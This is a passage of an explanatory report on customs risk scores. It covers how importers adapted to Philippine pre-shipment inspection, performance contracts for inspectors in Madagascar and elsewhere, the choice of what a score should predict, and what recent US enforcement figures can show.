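*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) looks for ways to detect drift caused by a model's own predictions. Customs could test for this drift by using a new score on a random half of importers and keeping the old one for the rest. If only the importers given the new score changed their behavior, the new score probably caused the change.

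### How Philippine importers avoided inspection

The clearest evidence of adaptation in customs comes from the Philippine reform. The government hired private companies to check the value and tariff code of goods before they left the exporting country. From November 1989 to February 1992, it required these checks only for imports from nine Asian countries, including Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore. Shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt. The government cut this limit without warning, to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November.

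*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) compared imports from the nine countries with imports from all other countries, which did not need these checks. The table shows the share of import value in each category before the first cut and after the second.

| Type of shipment | Nine countries, before | Nine countries, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
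| Under $500 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sent to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Export processing zones are areas where licensed manufacturers can import materials without paying duty. Goods sent there were also exempt from the checks. In Yang's main estimate, the reform reduced the share of import value in shipments of $500 to $5,000 by 1.7 percentage points and increased the share going to the zones by 2.7 points. The combined share of all three categories rose by 1 point, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 3.5. The reform may therefore have reduced duty avoidance somewhat, increased it or left it unchanged.

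The shift was generally larger for goods with high tariffs, which suggests that importers were avoiding duty and not just the inconvenience of a check. It was also larger for goods imported in large volumes. Yang's explanation is that using a zone is expensive to set up but takes little effort afterward, so importers switch only when enough duty is at stake. Once they have paid the setup cost, they may avoid more duty than before.

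Yang estimates that over 15 months the reform cost the government a net $36.8 million. It gained $24.6 million, mostly in duty on small shipments, but lost $33.3 million in duty on goods that moved to the zones and spent $28 million on extra checks. The move wasn't always illegal, since a manufacturer could stop paying duty by relocating to a zone. Even perfect inspection of every shipment would not have recovered duty lost this way. Yang also couldn't observe goods that importers had begun to smuggle in without declaring them.

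Exemptions for low-value parcels create a similar incentive to keep declared values under the limit. But the Philippine data are more than 30 years old and cover commercial shipments, so they can't show how many of today's online sellers respond this way. The evidence on drugs is weaker still. Yang suggests that more searches of air passengers encouraged traffickers to use cargo instead, but didn't measure the shift.

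An inspection program can reduce fraud overall even if tightening one of its rules mainly moves fraud elsewhere. *Integrity for Hire* (Yang, 2008) found that countries collected much more import duty after hiring private inspectors, while their other tax revenue changed little. *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga) estimated that such programs reduced fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and had no significant effect in Indonesia.

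In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, someone with two profitable ways to cheat stops only when checks make both unprofitable, so checking only one may achieve nothing. Finding the best way to allocate a fixed number of inspections across many overlapping routes is computationally intractable, but the problem becomes manageable if the agency can pay for as many inspections as are worth their cost. This suggests that before tightening a rule, customs agencies should look at which other routes goods could take, and watch those routes afterward.

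### What agencies can do about it

Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy as a defense, because details of a rule can leak and outsiders can learn about it by watching its decisions. An importer with hundreds of shipments can observe many decisions. Secrecy can also weaken deterrence if traders underestimate their chance of inspection. An agency might do better to publicize how often it inspects while keeping its criteria private.

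Random selection is harder to exploit, because knowing how it works doesn't help a trader predict the next inspection. If customs opened exactly every third container, importers could cheat on the other two, but they can't tell which containers are safe if each has a one-third probability of being opened. Randomly inspecting some low-scoring shipments also leaves no route completely safe and supplies data for checking the score. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of inspection deters few people by itself.

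Agencies can also base scores on information that is hard to fake. A record of factory output is harder to fake than a declared price because it has to agree with purchases, wages and electricity use. The factory and ownership data planned for the Detective Border are attractive for this reason, but they take more effort to collect, and small honest companies may struggle to supply them. For information that is useful but easy to fake, such as the declared price, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's results support checking more of it rather than ignoring it.

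Higher penalties let an agency inspect less. In the inspection game, raising the fine from 40 to 180 cuts the inspection rate needed for deterrence from 33.3 to 10 percent. But inspectors sometimes accuse honest traders, and a larger fine does those traders more harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an organization that ignores this harm will choose the harshest penalty allowed and few checks, while one that considers it will choose milder penalties and more checks. A larger fine also lets corrupt officers demand larger bribes.

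A penalty deters only importers who expect to pay it. The White House complains that some foreign companies treat American customs penalties as a manageable cost of doing business. Executive Order 14411 calls for larger bonds, which guarantee payment in advance, and for importers to hold more assets in the United States. These rules could deter a shell company that would ignore a bigger fine, but they also make importing more expensive for small companies that have never cheated.

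## What inspectors want and what the score is told to predict

A customs agency would have to decide what its inspections are for even if its records were complete, its inspectors were honest and traders never adapted. Most agencies want to collect the duty they are owed, keep dangerous goods out, discourage fraud, let trade move quickly, treat similar traders alike, and learn what is arriving. A risk score usually predicts something related to only one or two of these goals, and the choice of what it predicts affects which containers officers open.

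### Four shipments and time to open one

Suppose an officer can open only one of four shipments. Shipment A has a 60 percent chance of yielding $500 in unpaid duty, and B has a 10 percent chance of yielding $20,000. C has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a dangerous item. D comes from an importer whose goods no officer has ever inspected.

| Shipment | Expected recovery | Chance that the inspection finds nothing | Goal that puts it first |
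|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | 40% | Few needless delays |
| B | $2,000 | 90% | Revenue |
| C | None | 99.9% | Safety |
| D | Unknown | Unknown | Knowledge |

An agency that judges itself by its hit rate would also choose A. To compare C with B, an agency has to put a dollar value on harm. Inspecting C is worth more than $2,000 only if the dangerous item would do more than $2 million in damage, since 0.1 percent of $2 million is $2,000. A bomb would do that much damage, but a batch of faulty phone chargers might not.

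D could be the best choice even for revenue. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that its importer underpays by $1,000 on every shipment, and 200 more shipments are on the way. Opening D recovers only $50 on average. But if officers then collected the full duty on the other 200, the inspection would bring in another $10,000 on average.

Which shipment to open for deterrence depends on how traders react, which the table doesn't show. Catching B's importer might frighten others who owe large sums, while opening D might surprise an importer who thought nobody checked. Equal treatment concerns how an agency spreads inspections over many shipments. It might require that importers with similar goods and records face similar chances of inspection, regardless of which shipment is worth the most.

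### Who sets the priorities

Developers make some of these choices, as DATE's researchers did when they decided how much weight to give revenue in training.

In 2007 Congress put safety far ahead of speed by requiring scans of all US-bound containers at foreign ports by July 2012. CBP had not met this requirement by October 2012, when GAO reported that the government had extended the deadline by two years. CBP was also still working out what its security score should detect. It had set up working groups to write a new definition of "national security," 13 years after it introduced the Automated Targeting System.

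Cameroon's budget law set customs a revenue target of CFAF 499 billion for 2010, about a quarter of the national budget, according to the World Bank's *Cameroon Increases Customs Revenues by Implementing Performance Contracts* (2010). Customs managers also measured how fast officers processed declarations. In February 2010 they introduced performance contracts for inspectors, as Cantens, Raballand and Djeuwo (2011) describe in *Cameroon Customs reform*.

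Madagascar adopted similar contracts in October 2016 for 15 inspectors at Toamasina, its main port. The World Bank's *Customs Reforms in Madagascar* lists seven initial indicators, covering clearance speed, revenue and fraud detection. Raballand's slides, *Some lessons of customs reforms in Madagascar*, report that managers based the targets on the median of the previous two years and checked results every month. The best inspector each quarter earned a $1,000 bonus, and poor performers risked a transfer to a less desirable post. The threat of transfer mattered more because bribes could far exceed any bonus.

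These indicators can influence an inspector's choice of container as much as a risk score does. One was the share of declarations sent for physical inspection in which the inspector found fraud. An inspector trying to raise that share would favor A over B. Chalendard and colleagues note that inspectors also received 5 to 20 percent of the fines they issued. This rewards finding violations but not preventing them. Managers had to change several indicators because of "gaming" and new forms of collusion.

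The World Bank credits the reforms with helping to double customs revenue in four years. Revenue rose by 93 percent from 2014 to 2018, but it had already grown by 16 percent in 2015, before the contracts began. As a share of the economy, it rose from 4.9 percent in 2014 to 5.7 percent in 2017. After a new president took office in 2019, customs weakened the contracts' penalties and monitoring.

Niger's contracts use the same three kinds of goals. According to the World Bank, heads of customs offices later signed their own contracts, with efficiency criteria for every step from the arrival of goods to payment. Customs computers already record clearance times, duty and fraud findings, which makes these goals easy to put in a contract. Deterrence and knowledge are much harder to measure, and an inspector who pursued them could miss the targets.

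### When officers override a score

Officers who are free to depart from a score can correct for its narrow target. At five of the six CBP targeting units that GAO visited in its 2012 audit, officers ran extra searches of their own after finishing their assigned reviews. Some of these searches were for drugs, which the national security score was not designed to detect.

Officers may also notice when a score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who used a risk score to decide which calls about child welfare to investigate. Software had miscalculated some scores, and staff were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong, apparently because they used other information about the case.

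Human judgment also did better in a tax experiment in Senegal. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors chose half of the country's annual tax audits and a simple risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, which also detected 47 percent less evasion. Another version of the paper gives the evasion figure as 89 percent, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but the inspectors' choices did better in both versions. Inspectors may have had information that the algorithm lacked, or they may have worked harder on cases they had picked themselves.

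*Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared how officials and algorithms valued property for tax in Senegal's capital, using professional assessors' estimates as an independent benchmark. The algorithms were more accurate. They also treated owners more equally, giving similar properties more similar values and distinguishing better between cheap and expensive ones. Customs has no such benchmark for most shipments, so it is harder to tell whether overriding a risk score improved the decision.

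Some overrides serve the officer's own interests. Madagascar's inspectors can move a declaration from document review to physical inspection or, in exceptional cases, the other way. Raballand reports that inspectors at the main port kept failing to act on risk messages even after the messages improved. He concludes that they generally knew how to detect fraud but had strong financial incentives not to.

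### What inspections cost honest traders

The Madagascar trial of risk comments gives a rough idea of how often officers stop shipments without finding fraud. Comments added more than three times as many scans as fraud findings, so even if every extra finding came from an extra scan, about 7 in 10 of the extra scans led to no recorded fraud. Comments also lengthened clearance times, which Chalendard and colleagues measured only until an inspector finished assessing the declaration. Their figures therefore leave out delays in payment or in collecting goods from the port.

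Counting these costs can change which shipments are worth opening. Suppose a physical examination costs a trader $1,000 in fees and lost time, and customs counts this cost only when the trader is honest. Opening A then costs honest traders an average of $400, more than the $300 it recovers. Opening B costs them an average of $900 but recovers $2,000. An agency that counted these costs would leave A closed, even though A is by far the most likely to contain a violation.

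Reviews after release avoid delays at the port but still take work. PwC (2026), a consulting firm that advises importers, surveyed companies about their dealings with CBP over the previous five years. Requests for information made up 39 percent of the responses, and penalties and other enforcement actions made up 6 percent. Most companies prepared for customs audits by hand or with only basic automation, so answering CBP's questions can take a lot of staff time.

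Agencies may be able to reduce these costs without catching less. Madagascar cut the share of declarations sent for physical inspection from 60 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2018, and the World Bank says fraud detection improved over that period. *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* found that better targeting might let border officers screen fewer people while still intercepting a suitable amount of risky material. Neither result shows how much time or money honest people saved.

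### How to recognize a wrong target

Objective misspecification is a gap between what a system is built to maximize and what its users want. To separate it from problems with the data, we can imagine that officers had inspected every past shipment perfectly and recorded every result correctly, and that the agency trained its score on those records and used it to choose among new shipments. If a problem would disappear under these conditions, it came from faulty observation; otherwise, the target may be wrong.

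| Problem | Would it remain? | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The score misses fraud in a group that officers never opened | No | Observation |
| Inspectors took bribes and recorded frauds as clean | No | Observation |
| The score ranks A above B, but the agency wants revenue | Yes | Target |
| The score ignores delays to honest traders | Yes | Target |
| The score ignores the fraud an inspection would deter | Yes | Target |

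Rare fraud and concept drift would also remain problems if inspections were perfect, even with the right target. Unlike a wrong target, both would be solved by a score that predicted every inspection result correctly. Perfect prediction would not help an agency whose score predicts only whether a shipment is fraudulent. If A and B were both fraudulent, they would get the same score, and an officer who chose between them at random would give up $19,500 half the time.

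DATE's results in Nigeria come close to a real version of this test, because officers there had inspected nearly everything. At a 1 percent inspection rate, the model's fraud output had the higher hit rate, but its revenue output recovered more duty. The two outputs came from the same model and data but selected different inspections because they had different targets.

Deterrence is harder to measure because even perfect inspection would show only how much fraud occurred, not how much would have occurred if customs had inspected more or fewer shipments. An agency that wants to deter fraud therefore needs a different prediction target and different evidence, such as a comparison of similar importers who faced different inspection rates.

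### Why a better fit to the records is not enough

The case against judging a score by inspection results alone can be set out in four steps:

1. A risk score trained on past inspections predicts the findings that officers record.
2. The agency also cares about fraud that officers don't detect, fraud that inspections deter, and delays to honest traders.
3. The recorded findings don't measure any of these.
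4. A better fit to the findings therefore can't show, by itself, that the agency is meeting its goals.

The third step needs a qualification for delay, because Madagascar's customs agency has some data on it. Its system records when a broker files each declaration and when an inspector finishes assessing it. But if a model is trained only to predict fraud, those times are not part of its target or its hit rate.

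Suppose 100,000 shipments arrive each year and officers inspect 1,000. In the first year, 1,000 shipments are fraudulent and officers catch 100 of them. The agency then adopts a more accurate score, and officers catch 150 the next year. But importers with low scores notice that nobody checks them, and the number of fraudulent shipments doubles to 2,000. The inspection records show the hit rate rising from 10 to 15 percent, but they don't include the missed frauds, which rise from 900 to 1,850.

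Recorded fraud can also rise much faster than revenue. In the Madagascar trial, risk comments roughly doubled recorded fraud but raised tax collections by only about 1 percent. A manager who judged the comments by recorded fraud would have valued them far more than one who judged them by revenue.

Research on income tax suggests that deterrence can matter more than the money an audit recovers. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) found that each dollar the US Internal Revenue Service spent on audits initially brought in $2.17 on average. The study also used randomly selected audits to estimate how much more audited taxpayers paid in later years. This later revenue was at least three times the initial amount, so the audits directly recovered at most a quarter of the total.

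In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) studied whether long-run deterrence should change whom Pakistan's tax authority audits. Using data from years when the authority chose audits completely at random, they trained models to predict an audit's immediate revenue, its effect on long-run revenue, and its cost. Choosing audits for immediate revenue did worse than choosing them for long-run deterrence. The actual program lost about 173,000 rupees per audit, while their best policy was expected to gain 285,000.

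Importers may respond differently from taxpayers. A taxpayer usually files again the next year, but a dishonest importer can close one company and open another, or might switch to a port with fewer checks after being caught. The tax studies show that the choice of target can matter a great deal, but they don't show how much deterrence a container inspection produces.

### Three replies to the argument

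Random inspections can supply much of the missing evidence. The agency can use them to estimate how much fraud its officers miss and, if it follows the inspected importers afterward, to see whether those importers changed their behavior. This won't show how inspections affect importers who only hear about them. To measure that, the agency has to vary the inspection rate across whole groups. Even with this evidence, it still has to decide how much each goal matters.

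Human selection has the same blind spot, because officers also learn mainly from the shipments they or their colleagues have opened. The blind spot affects any method that an agency evaluates only by what its inspections find, so it is not a reason to prefer officers' judgment to a score. But a score can make a wrong target more harmful by applying it at every port, whereas officers at different ports may have different priorities.

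A third reply is that some agencies mainly want revenue. Customs collects 48 percent of Madagascar's tax revenue, so predicting unpaid duty may be a sensible target there. But most customs revenue comes from importers' declarations rather than from duty added by inspectors. In Niger, the extra duty frontline inspectors collected in the first nine months of their contracts was only about 0.3 percent of annual receipts. If weaker deterrence had led importers to pay 1 percent less, Niger would have lost about three times as much as the inspectors added. Even an agency that cares only about revenue therefore needs to know how its inspections affect how honestly importers declare. A low hit rate can be good news for such an agency, because enough deterrence drives the hit rate to zero in the inspection game.

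### What the US enforcement totals can show

American enforcement figures show how little a rise in recorded findings can prove. The White House compared the 526 days before President Trump's second inauguration in January 2025 with the 526 days after it. The report came from trade adviser Peter Navarro's office, according to Fortune.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments with discrepancies found after release | 93,744 | 323,677 | +245% |
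| Revenue assessed | $9.6 billion | $25.8 billion | +169% |
| Average per shipment | about $102,000 | about $80,000 | −22% |

At least three explanations fit the rise in discrepancies: more fraud, higher tariffs and better targeting. The invented figures below show how each could cause the rise on its own, assuming that CBP counts only errors that change the duty owed.

| | Before | More fraud | Higher tariffs | Better targeting |
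|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations with errors | 3 million | 10.36 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| Share of errors that change the duty | 25% | 25% | 86.3% | 25% |
| Share of those that CBP finds | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 43.2% |
| Discrepancies found | 94,000 | 324,000 | 324,000 | 324,000 |

Tariffs can have this effect because an error matters only if it changes the duty. If cables from Vietnam and Malaysia both enter duty-free, naming the wrong country costs the government nothing. Once the rates differ, the same mistake creates a discrepancy in the duty owed. Customs duties reached $195 billion in fiscal year 2025, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, according to Fox News' *CBP announces record-breaking $200 billion tariff revenue amid Trump administration enforcement push*.

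The government also began charging duty on many low-value parcels that used to enter duty-free, as Fredly (2025) reports in *$1 Billion Collected Since Low-Cost Shipments Loophole Closed, CBP Says*. More than a billion such parcels arrived in fiscal year 2024, compared with about 38 million ordinary import entries, according to Texas Border Business' *Over $88B in Trade Revenue Collected in FY 2024 Alone*. If CBP's count includes parcels, discrepancies in 0.023 percent of a billion parcels would account for the whole increase.

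More fraud is plausible because higher tariffs increase the reward for cheating. But CBP issued only 10 percent more trade penalties in fiscal year 2025 than the year before, 2,432 compared with 2,204, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Many of the new discrepancies may have been honest mistakes, but the increase could also be small because penalty cases take time or because CBP often collects the missing duty without imposing a penalty.

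CBP completed only 48 more audits in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024, while revenue from its reviews of import entries rose from $668 million to $34.4 billion. PwC sees this as a sign of better targeting and suggests that data analytics may have contributed. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Customs enforcement efforts see mixed results in first half of FY 2025*, $20.3 billion of that revenue came in during the first half of the fiscal year, which ended in March 2025. Most of the year's tariff increases took effect after that, so higher tariffs alone can't easily explain the jump. Better targeting could explain it, but so could a few very large cases or a change in how CBP counts this revenue.

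The review figures are also hard to reconcile with the White House's. If both measured the same thing, at least $24.8 billion of the $25.8 billion assessed after the inauguration would have come by September 2025, leaving no more than $1 billion for the remaining nine months. The two sets of figures probably measure different things, so the jump in review revenue can't explain the White House's totals.

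The fall in the average assessment is also inconclusive. Higher tariffs raise the duty owed on each error, but they can also turn many small errors into discrepancies. Better targeting could uncover larger cases or reach smaller ones that CBP used to ignore. CBP might also have reviewed many more shipments without choosing them any better. Because all these discrepancies emerged after release, they are weak evidence of how well CBP chooses which containers to open at the port.

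CBP could distinguish between some of these explanations with data it has or could collect. The number of shipments it reviewed in each period would give a hit rate. Recalculating the assessments at 2024 tariff rates would show how much of the revenue increase came directly from higher duties. The random sample of entry summaries that CBP uses to estimate lost revenue could show whether errors had become more common, at least among imports that have entry summaries.
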